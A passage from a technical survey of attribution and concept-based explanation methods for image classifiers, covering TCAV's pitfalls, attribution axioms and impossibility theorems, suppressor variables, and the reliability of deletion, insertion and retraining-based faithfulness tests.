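A network that ignored colour got the same TCAV score as the network that used colour most, and a higher score than two others that used it. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably distorted the TCAV scores. The score may also have been high because TCAV counts positive responses regardless of their size, so even a tiny positive response in every picture would give a score of 1.0.

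### How a direction can be present but unused

A layer with two units shows how the correlation can cause this error. The first unit is +1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones. The second is +1 for green and −1 for red. The rest of the network uses only the first unit as its score for "vertical", so colour does not affect the score, even though the layer encodes it and it is correlated with the class.

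Suppose we compute the "green" direction by subtracting the average activations of the red bars from those of the green bars. Nine in ten green bars are vertical, so their average is (0.8, 1), and the average of the red bars is (−0.8, −1). The "green" direction is therefore proportional to (0.8, 1). Moving along it also raises the first unit, so the "vertical" score rises in every picture and the TCAV score is 1.0. Repeating this with other samples doesn't help, because green bars are mostly vertical in every sample.

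A trained linear classifier could avoid the error in this example, since the second unit perfectly separates the colours. But if the second unit were noisy, the classifier could improve its accuracy by also using orientation. If the layer encoded no colour information at all, the classifier could still use orientation to classify the colour correctly 90 percent of the time, and its "green" direction would be the "vertical" direction.

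Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found similar errors with a skin lesion classifier. They trained it on photographs without microscope lenses, then inserted a picture of a lens into some of the melanoma photographs used to test the explanations. They measured TCAV importance as the distance from the neutral value, |TCAV − 0.5| / 0.5. The lens scored high whether they found the concept direction with a trained classifier or by subtracting averages. The network cannot have learned the lens as a shortcut, although it might still respond to an unfamiliar object.

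### Replies to the objection

Defenders of TCAV can point out that it does more than detect correlations. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between encoding a concept, which the linear classifier's accuracy measures, and using it, which the derivative is meant to measure. In the two-unit example, the derivative along the pure colour direction (0, 1) is zero, as it should be, so the error comes from finding the wrong direction. TCAV can also give the right answer, as it did in an experiment with captions on photographs.

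One remedy is to choose better examples. If half of the green bars and half of the red bars are vertical, subtracting the averages gives the pure colour direction. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and mesh, instead of from random pictures. But balancing the examples requires knowing which other features are correlated with the concept. Relative CAVs are also limited, because they mainly show which of several concepts matters more.

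Rane and colleagues instead analyse many concepts together. Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, counting the correct label as one of the concepts. When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. In the network whose training images never contained the lens, ICON attributed less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers to it. When Rane and colleagues trained networks with lenses in up to 90 percent of the melanoma images, the lens's share of the importance in the final output rose to 43 percent.

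ICON's share still does not measure reliance. The network with the 43 percent share lost only 7 percentage points of accuracy when tested without the lenses. Giving the shared credit to the stronger candidate could also hide a shortcut that almost coincides with the correct label. Rane and colleagues recommend using ICON to choose which concepts to test more directly.

A more direct test is to change the activations substantially along the concept's direction, or remove that direction, and observe the output. This avoids counting tiny effects and shows whether the rest of the network uses the direction, but not whether the direction represents the concept. In the two-unit example, removing the direction (0.8, 1) reduces the "vertical" score of a green vertical bar from 1 to about 0.12, although the network ignores colour. CRAFT's Sobol scores have the same limitation if a direction combines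 two concepts.

Edited images can test whether a direction represents the intended concept. Klotz built pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching autoencoder entries responded to that attribute and not to others. For the bars, recolouring a vertical bar should change the activations along a true "green" direction, while rotating a green bar should not. If a direction passes this check, removing it shows whether the network is sensitive to the colour information in that direction. Measuring reliance would require shuffling the amount of "green" among labelled pictures and checking whether accuracy falls. The network could also carry colour in other directions, so a small fall would not prove that it does not rely on colour.

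## What theory says attributions can and cannot show

The coloured bars show that one method can mislead people about one network. Theorists have asked more generally what anyone could conclude from an attribution, even one computed perfectly.

### What the axioms guarantee

Defenders of Integrated Gradients and SHAP often appeal to axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should supposedly have. Three come up most often:

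- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output on the picture minus its output on the baseline.
- **Sensitivity to a differing feature:** if the picture and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A companion rule, often called "dummy", gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two other models, its attribution is the sum of theirs.

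Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the difference in output among the features. A method that always assigned all of it to the top left pixel would be complete. The rule about a single differing feature rarely applies to photographs, which differ from a black baseline in almost every pixel. The dummy rule guarantees that a feature with a nonzero score affects the output for some input, but in a neural network nearly every pixel does. Linearity and the dummy rule together ensure that a feature's score stays the same when a term that doesn't involve the feature is added to the model.

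In combination, the axioms leave a method little freedom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a smooth model f satisfies certain conditions, any method that obeys completeness, the dummy rule and linearity gives

attribution = ∇f × (x − x′) + remainder

where x is the picture and x′ the baseline. The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attribution. The axioms therefore lead back to something close to gradient times input, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that its known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges, may carry over. They consider completeness and the dummy rule too restrictive and keep only linearity.

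The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that the guarantees of Integrated Gradients hold for whatever baseline and path the user picks. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero even if it belongs to the object that the model recognises. Their best method averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines of random noise. It satisfies the same axioms as the version with a black baseline, but it ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

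### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature's attribution score shows how the model would respond if that feature changed. For example, would the model's horse score fall if the watermark were slightly fainter?

Suppose w is the opacity of a watermark, from 0 (absent) to 1, and a photograph has w = 0.6. Four models use only w, and all of them give this photograph a score of 1. They behave differently elsewhere:

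| Score between w = 0.5 and w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0 | Attribution to the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

With w = 0 as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0, so the attribution contains no information about the score's slope near 0.6. A watermark can have an attribution of 0 even if the model responds strongly to small changes in its opacity, or an attribution of 1 even if the model doesn't respond to them at all.

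The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way within this range and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units meet this second condition.

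Let A and B be two possible behaviours within the range, such as "flat" and "rising". A user sees the attribution Φ(f) of a model f and answers "B" with probability h(Φ(f)). For any complete and linear method, and any rule h the user might adopt,

min over A-models of [1 − h(Φ(f))] + min over B-models of h(Φ(f)) ≤ 1

The first term is the user's lowest chance of being right about a model that behaves like A, and the second is the same for B. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so by this measure the attribution is no better than guessing.

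The proof works like the table. Bilodeau and colleagues build a model as a sum of functions of single features. Linearity then lets them consider feature j by itself, and completeness fixes its score:

Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline)

The average depends on what the model does far from the picture. Changing the slope of the straight line there can give the average, and hence the attribution, any value without changing the model's behaviour near the picture. An A-model and a B-model can therefore have the same attribution. The user must answer "B" with the same probability h for both, so the chance of being right is 1 − h for the A-model and h for the B-model, which add up to 1.

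This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions for trained networks are random, but it does show that completeness and linearity alone can't justify conclusions about how a model responds. The attributions in the table are also correct answers to a different question, since they give the exact effect of removing the watermark. But even this interpretation fails when features interact. Suppose two watermarks have opacities w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1, and the baseline has neither:

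- Either watermark is enough: S = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂
- The model needs both: S = w₁w₂

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each watermark an attribution of ½ in both models. Yet removing one watermark leaves the first model's score at 1 and reduces the second's to 0.

### Results on average and in trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the curves axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is random. They proved that, under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and half of the curves.

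They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them small-image datasets. They tested whether a feature's attribution could predict which direction of change in that feature would raise the output more, and whether it could predict if the output was unusually responsive to the feature. They found the correct answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

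However, the image tests used single pixels as features. Changing one pixel usually has little effect on a classifier, so these tests don't show how well the methods would do with a whole watermark.

### When inference is possible

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient succeeds where complete and linear methods can fail, because it measures the slope directly. But how small a change must be depends on how sharply the model's output bends near the picture, which the gradient doesn't measure.

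They also propose changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the user wants to know if the output rises by at least ε when the feature increases by up to δ, and the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature. If the user tries n random values, this test never raises a false alarm, and

chance of detecting the effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a chance of about 92 percent. With ten features varying independently, similar reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A user can therefore easily vary the opacity of a whole watermark, but can't practically test every combination of values for its thousands of pixels. This is another reason to edit concepts instead of pixels, although the user still has to know L to be sure of the result.

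Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that the problem extends beyond complete and linear methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other examples more than the prediction alone does. For tabular data, they prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the model is restricted to functions with small gradients and little curvature, and SHAP does when the model is restricted to shallow trees. They therefore suggest giving users information about the model's stability along with the explanation. They consider the problem less serious for debugging than for legal or safety decisions, where people need explanations they can depend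 on.

Attributions can fail for simple models too. In response to Bilodeau and colleagues, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features. In the example with two watermarks, a score of 1 for the pair would be correct for both models, because removing both watermarks reduces either model's output from 1 to 0. But that score wouldn't show whether one watermark is enough for an output of 1.

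*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper with a computer-checked proof, shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable (unchanged when the model is retrained) and complete (ordering every pair of features). For example, retraining may produce the television model instead of the equally accurate couch model, and a faithful ranking has to change between the two. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. Permutation importance has the same limit. It correctly gives the two models opposite rankings, so it is not stable.

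### Changing the heat map without changing the prediction

Most saliency methods explain raw class scores instead of softmax probabilities. However, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradients of raw scores can change arbitrarily while every prediction stays the same. The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A developer can therefore add any function g of the picture to the scores of all classes:

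new Sᵢ(x) = Sᵢ(x) + g(x)

new gradient = ∇Sᵢ(x) + ∇g(x)

Suppose a picture scores 3 for "horse" and 1 for "car", which gives "horse" a probability of 0.88 if these are the only classes. The top left pixel has a brightness of 1. If we add g, five times that pixel's brightness, to both scores, they become 8 and 6, and the probability is still 0.88. But the gradient of the "horse" score at that pixel increases by 5, so a gradient heat map may highlight the corner. If Integrated Gradients or SHAP explains the raw score, linearity adds the attribution of g to its map too.

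*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with VGG19, a standard image network. After the alteration, heat maps from the raw scores highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the picture, while maps from the probabilities did not change.

The altered maps are faithful to the raw score, but part of that score, g, has no effect on the classification. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two classes' scores, removes g but doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by mε. If ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by 10 while the loss hardly changes. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero when the network is confident, so noise can easily dominate it.

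Nobody deliberately adds such functions to ordinary networks, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the maps look sensible because the raw scores partly reflect what pictures of each class look like. The gradient of the horse score would then show which changes make a picture more typical of horses, and these may differ from what the network uses to tell horses from cars.

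To test this idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks whose scores described the data better. Gradient maps from these networks better identified pixels that could change without reducing accuracy. Even when tested on a standard network, they identified such pixels better than that network's own maps did. A convincing map may therefore reflect the structure of the pictures more than how the particular network works. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using raw-score gradients for interpretation. For people who have to use them, they recommend networks trained this way, although the training reduced accuracy from 78 to 72 percent in their main experiment.

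### Suppressors

An attribution can also describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with a model that has only two features. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

where d is noise. The model predicts the sign of x₁ − x₂. The noise cancels, so the model makes no errors, although x₂ by itself contains no information about y. This makes x₂ a suppressor, like the background brightness in the toy horse detector.

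If d has a standard normal distribution, a model that uses only x₁ is wrong about 16 percent of the time. Shuffling x₂ makes the original model wrong more often, about 24 percent of the time. The model then computes y + d − d′, where d′ is the noise from another example. The difference d − d′ has a variance of 2, and the model errs whenever this difference is opposite in sign to y and larger in magnitude.

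The model gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 1 and −1, so a gradient map highlights both equally. Wilming and colleagues analysed a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. They found that Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, standard LRP and permutation importance also give x₂ a nonzero score. Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

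Whether these methods are wrong depends on what someone wants to know about x₂:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does x₂ alone help to predict y? | No, accuracy is 50% |
| Does editing only x₂ change the model's output? | Yes |
| Does shuffling x₂ cause errors? | Yes, in about 24% of cases |
| Would a new model do worse without x₂? | Yes, it would make about 16% errors |
| Does the output change if d itself changes? | No, because x₁ changes too |

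A method that marks x₂ is wrong if the question is which features are informative, but right if the question is which features the model relies on, because the model's accuracy depends on x₂. The last row matters for experiments with images. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of the object and x₂ is the brightness of the background. Turning on a lamp brightens both and leaves the output unchanged, but brightening only the background in an image editor changes the output.

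Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most users need to know about informativeness. They propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct for that effect. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another feature, and an auditor could mistake this for discrimination.

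Haufe and colleagues also object to the common test of whether removing a high-scoring feature reduces performance. Removing x₂ reduces performance, so a method that marks x₂ passes. But this is the correct result for someone who wants to know what the model relies on. If a new camera recorded the background brightness incorrectly, the model would make errors, and its owner would want to know that the model depends on that brightness.

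Some methods, such as Pattern, do give x₂ a score of zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output x₁ − x₂ equals y, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. But in the earlier example, Pattern would give the television the same score as the couch, even though the model ignores televisions. Haufe and colleagues' rule allows this because it only forbids marking features unrelated to the label. They describe the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

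Identifying a feature as a shortcut therefore requires evidence that the model relies on it and that it is informative about the class. A watermark that the model relies on is probably a shortcut if it is much more common in one class, but it may be a suppressor if it is equally common in all classes. For example, Clark and colleagues note that a model could use the visible part of a translucent watermark to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Hiding that part from the model could then cause new errors, just as hiding x₂ raises the error rate from 0 to at least 16 percent.

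## Tests that delete pixels and measure the effect

Researchers usually check by experiment whether a particular heat map is right about a particular network, because the theorems do not settle this. They delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. If the map is faithful, deleting those pixels should lower the score more than deleting others.

### Deletion and insertion curves

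Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most popular versions of this test in 2018. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define them as follows:

1. Rank the N pixels or regions of a picture by attribution, highest first.
2. For deletion, replace the top region with a baseline such as black, grey or blur, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left. Run the model at every step.
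3. For insertion, start from the baseline alone and put the original regions back in the same order.
4. Average the probability of the class over all the steps.

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(picture without its top k regions)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(baseline with only the top k regions restored)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose a model's "horse" score for a photograph is the sum of contributions from four regions: 0.6 from the watermark, 0.2 from the horse, 0.1 from a hurdle and 0 from the sky. Of two maps, one ranks the regions correctly and the other puts the watermark last.

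| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, horse, hurdle, sky | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.800 |
| Horse, hurdle, sky, watermark | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.475 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.425 |

The first region deleted lowers the score at all four steps, and the last lowers it at only one. The curve therefore drops most steeply when the regions that contribute most are deleted first.

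Tests that delete pixels in order of attribution depend only on that order, so they cannot check the sizes of the attributions. A map that gives the watermark 100 and the horse 99 scores the same as one that gives them 0.6 and 0.2. Faithfulness correlation takes sizes into account by deleting random sets of pixels and correlating each set's total attribution with the fall in the output.

### Redundant features

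In the example, deleting a region has the same effect whatever else is missing, but this isn't true of many models. As with occlusion, any test that deletes each region on its own misses two redundant watermarks, because deleting either one changes nothing.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined a test that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting changes in the model's output with the attributions. A saliency map cannot score higher on this test by highlighting either watermark.

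Deletion curves do better because the deletions accumulate. Suppose a picture with two such watermarks also contains a horse and some sky, which the model ignores. A map that ranks both watermarks first gets deletion scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. A map that ranks one watermark first and the other last averages 0.75. But both maps get a perfect insertion score of 1, because the first watermark restores the prediction by itself.

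Sometimes no single ranking is best on both the insertion and deletion tests. Suppose a model recognises a horse if it sees either a head and legs, or a saddle and a rider. A ranking does best on insertion if it puts a complete pair first, such as the head and legs, since that pair is enough for the prediction. But the best ranking for deletion starts with one part of each pair, such as the head and the saddle, since removing both destroys the prediction.

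### Unnatural images

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so when the class score falls, the network may be reacting to the black patches rather than to the loss of evidence. Patches that look empty to people can still affect a network's prediction. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave networks images containing only a baseline, the fill used to replace deleted pixels. For most baselines, the networks confidently predicted a class.

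Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to estimate how much of the accuracy loss comes from such artefacts. They blurred the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet photographs first, up to 20 percent of each image, and measured the loss as the area F above the accuracy curve. They then blurred the lowest-ranked pixels first, which gave a smaller area U. Artefacts caused by this second order can account for at most U.

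The two orders may cause artefacts of different strength. To correct for this, Brocki and Chung repeated both measurements with heat maps borrowed from other, randomly chosen photographs. A borrowed map says nothing useful about the image, so both orders should remove equal amounts of information, and any difference between the new areas Fˢ and Uˢ should come from artefacts. This gives

part of F due to artefacts ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ

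A ResNet-50 lost 0.021 with random rankings, 0.038 with gradients, 0.048 with Integrated Gradients and 0.060 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Artefacts could explain at most 0.008 of the loss for random rankings and 0.002 to 0.004 for the others, too little to change the order.

This is good evidence that artefacts don't always ruin the comparison, at least with blur on this network. But it depends on borrowed maps causing artefacts as strong as those caused by the image's own maps. That might not be true if, for instance, blurring a dog along its own outline creates stranger pictures than blurring it along the outline of a bus.

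### Retraining after the deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a more radical remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR computes a heat map for every image, replaces a share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, and trains a new network on the altered images, so that blank pixels are a normal part of its training data. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels must have contained information that it could not get from the rest of the image. In a test on artificial data, accuracy began to fall only once 75 percent of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

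The original procedure trains five networks for every combination of attribution method and share of deleted pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three per combination, with eight methods and five shares from 10 to 90 percent. The resulting 120 networks were too many to train on ImageNet, so the test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. Grad-CAM and two of the paper's own methods did best. Integrated Gradients did poorly, although it satisfies completeness and the other axioms.

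The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. If ROAR blanks out the couches in the earlier example, the new network can use the televisions instead. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. Like retraining without a feature, ROAR therefore measures what information the images contain, but gives little evidence about which information the original model uses.

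The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map traces a horse precisely, the deletion leaves a horse-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high because the map was precise.

### Filling the gaps and removing in both orders

ROAD, short for RemOve And Debias, keeps the original network and makes the deleted pixels harder to notice. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Some of those neighbours may also have been deleted, so ROAD solves for all the deleted values together. In a row of pixels with the values 100, ?, ?, 40, the solution before adding noise is 80 and 60, since each is the average of the values on either side.

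Filling in deleted pixels by interpolation takes much less compute than retraining, and the test uses the model people want to know about. But interpolation can restore the information that was deleted. If a heat map highlights scattered pixels in a blue sky, interpolating from their neighbours fills them in with the same blue.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A plausible reason is that a blurry map deletes solid blocks, which a network or an interpolation cannot easily reconstruct from the surroundings, while a speckled map leaves informative pixels next to every deleted one. This bias may have helped Grad-CAM in the CIFAR-10 test, since its maps are blurry.

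Another remedy is to compare removing the most salient regions first with removing the least salient first. The second order produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse. Blücher and colleagues combined the two in 2024 as the symmetric relevance gain:

gain = insertion − deletion

In the four-region example, the correct ranking scores 0.7 and the other −0.05. If every altered picture loses the same small amount of probability, whichever region is missing, both terms fall equally and the gain doesn't change. But the subtraction doesn't remove artefacts whose strength depends on which region is missing. DiffROAR, a variant of ROAR, applies a similar comparison to retrained networks.

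### Do the tests agree with one another?

Tomsett and colleagues checked how consistent the tests' results were, as one would for a psychological questionnaire. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and used four methods to make heat maps for all 10,000 test pictures. As a control, they added an edge detector, which ignores the network. They changed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture to either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

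When the most salient pixels were changed first, gradient times input did best if the pixels were changed to the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were changed to random colours. The ranking reversed when the least salient pixels were changed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

If an edge detector scores highest on a test, the test measures something besides faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and deleting those areas has little effect on a network. Changing the pixels along an edge to the average colour also leaves the edge visible with a different contrast, so deleting the most salient pixels does too little damage.

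Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, and the least-salient-first test deletes these pixels first. Deleting them should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99 percent for 59 percent of the pictures and had little room to rise. On the 1,600 pictures where confidence was at most 80 percent, the methods with negative scores did better than random deletion.

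Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from picture to picture. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The averages over 10,000 pictures were precise, but they could not be used to predict which method would do best on the next picture. The tests may not be at fault, since the best method may really differ between pictures. Tomsett and colleagues also stress that they studied one model and one task, so their results show only that such tests can be unreliable.

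### The choice of baseline

Picard and colleagues extended the comparison of baselines to ImageNet. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with baselines that included black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a preferred method. The ranking for a vision transformer also depended on the baseline.

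Their analysis of a linear model shows why. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 1. Replacing the first with black changes the score by 0.3, and replacing the second changes it by 1, so the second matters more, as gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion correctly indicate. Shifting each pixel's brightness by 0.5 instead changes the score by 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first matters more, as the plain gradient indicates.

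Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient gives the best deletion score when the baseline adds uniform noise. Their proof has a slip. The noise is never negative, so it raises the model's score wherever the weight is positive, and the pixels with the lowest weights should come first in the deletion order. But the best order still depends only on the weights, whereas with a black baseline it depends on weight times brightness. The two baselines therefore measure different things, and neither order is wrong.

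Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50 because insertion starts from a picture that is all baseline, and about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured in the network's own features. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. This is worrying because a method can do well on insertion by quickly bringing the picture's features closer to those of the training data. The symmetric gain didn't solve the problem either, since its rankings of 12 methods still changed across 10 baselines. Picard and colleagues think it looked stable in earlier tests because those tests lacked baselines that remove much information.

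Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also produced stranger pictures. Image generators can fill gaps realistically, but they may restore the evidence that was deleted. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator will replace deleted snow with more snow. If the dog is deleted instead, the generator may fill that area with snow too.

Picard and colleagues instead generate a baseline picture for each network that makes the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the others. However, nobody knew the correct ranking of the methods, so it only makes the test more reasonable in principle.

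### Fifteen methods and nine scores

The comparison by Kavak and Wachinger shows how misleading a single score can be. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object and how similar the maps for different classes were. A similarity of 1 means the map is the same for every class. The table shows five of the 15 methods. The first two results come from ResNet-50 only, while the others are averages over two networks.

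| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Top pixel on the object | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.003 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 69% | 0.62 |
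| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 85% | 0.40 |

Deconvolution, an older method that sends signals backwards through the network, has a better deletion score than Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, even though its maps for "horse" and "car" would be practically identical. Its low insertion score reveals this problem. Guided Grad-CAM finds the object more often than any other method, but its attributions do not correlate with the changes in the output.

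Integrated Gradients with noise baselines clearly did best, but its faithfulness correlation was only 0.207. Part of its lead may come from the test, because Kavak and Wachinger always replaced deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour. The noise averages out to mid-grey, which is usually close to that colour. In a linear model, the method would therefore calculate almost exactly the change that the test measures, whereas with a black baseline it would calculate the effect of replacing pixels with black.

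### Searching for the best score

Some recent methods search directly for the ranking with the best score, rather than calculating an attribution and then testing it. The simplest, greedy search, divides a picture into patches and finds the one that best supports the prediction. It then repeatedly adds the patch that works best with those already chosen, until it has ranked them all. A patch counts as good if showing it raises the class score and removing it lowers the score.

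Greedy search is slow, because it tests every remaining patch at each step. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, speed it up by setting weak patches aside and rechecking only the most promising ones. They compared the methods on 5,000 photographs that a version of CLIP classified correctly, with 50 patches per photograph:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Model runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
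| Gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | not reported |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |

Greedy search greatly improved the insertion score. However, on μ-fidelity, a test that also takes the sizes of the attributions into account, it scored 0.174, below the gradient's 0.188.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce TRACE, a method that gives greedy search a better starting point. TRACE samples many fixed-size sets of patches, keeps those with the highest class scores and samples more like them. Greedy search then completes the ranking. This raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on the same version of CLIP, with 64 patches per picture. On another version of CLIP, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685, but deletion got worse, from 0.046 to 0.072. The set of patches that is enough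 for a prediction is not necessarily the set whose removal harms it most.

Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to draw maps with good deletion and insertion scores. The trained network takes only 0.016 seconds per picture. For one vision transformer, its maps had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines. Three steps of fine-tuning on each picture improved these to 0.122 and 0.649. During training, the method ranks whole regions instead of pixels, because a network that ranks single pixels could learn to produce fine patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses and have nothing to do with the object.

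The same concern applies to any method that optimises its own test. If a classifier reacts oddly to images with many pixels deleted, a method that searches thoroughly is more likely to exploit this than one that produces a simple heat map. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation. They also report improvements on ROAD and on a test of how well the maps match object outlines. But ROAD is another deletion test, and the outline test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

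Gu, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 photographs that CLIP had misclassified and used greedy search to find patches that supported the true class. With only the selected patches showing, the probability of the true class peaked at 0.74 on average. When the search targeted the wrong class that CLIP had chosen, the average peak was 0.89. The same photographs thus contain patches that strongly support either answer when the rest is hidden. The patches for the true class could help a developer find out what the model overlooked, but they cannot explain the answer it gave.

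### From a good score to reliance

A low deletion score shows that replacing a few regions of the image with the chosen baseline greatly lowers the class score. A high insertion score shows that a few regions are enough to restore it. Both scores describe the model's sensitivity to removal, and these findings hold even if a search found the regions by trial and error.

Deletion tests don't show whether the model's accuracy depends on the deleted regions. As with CaCE, a watermark can raise every horse score without changing any of the model's decisions. A faithful map may then rank the watermark first in every photograph, although the model doesn't rely on it.

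Averaging deletion scores over a dataset doesn't measure a feature's global importance, because the average describes the attribution method. The average can also hide the method's failures on rare shortcuts. If 2 percent of the photographs have a watermark and the method misses it in all of them, their deletion scores may be 0.5 instead of 0.1, but the average increases by only 0.008.

Brocki and Chung measured accuracy instead of the class score. Accuracy takes the correct labels into account and is closer to a measure of reliance. But the deleted pixels may show a watermark in one photograph and a horse's head in the next, so the loss of accuracy doesn't measure reliance on any one feature. Measuring reliance on watermarks still requires removing or scrambling the watermarks in every photograph, regardless of how the maps rank them.

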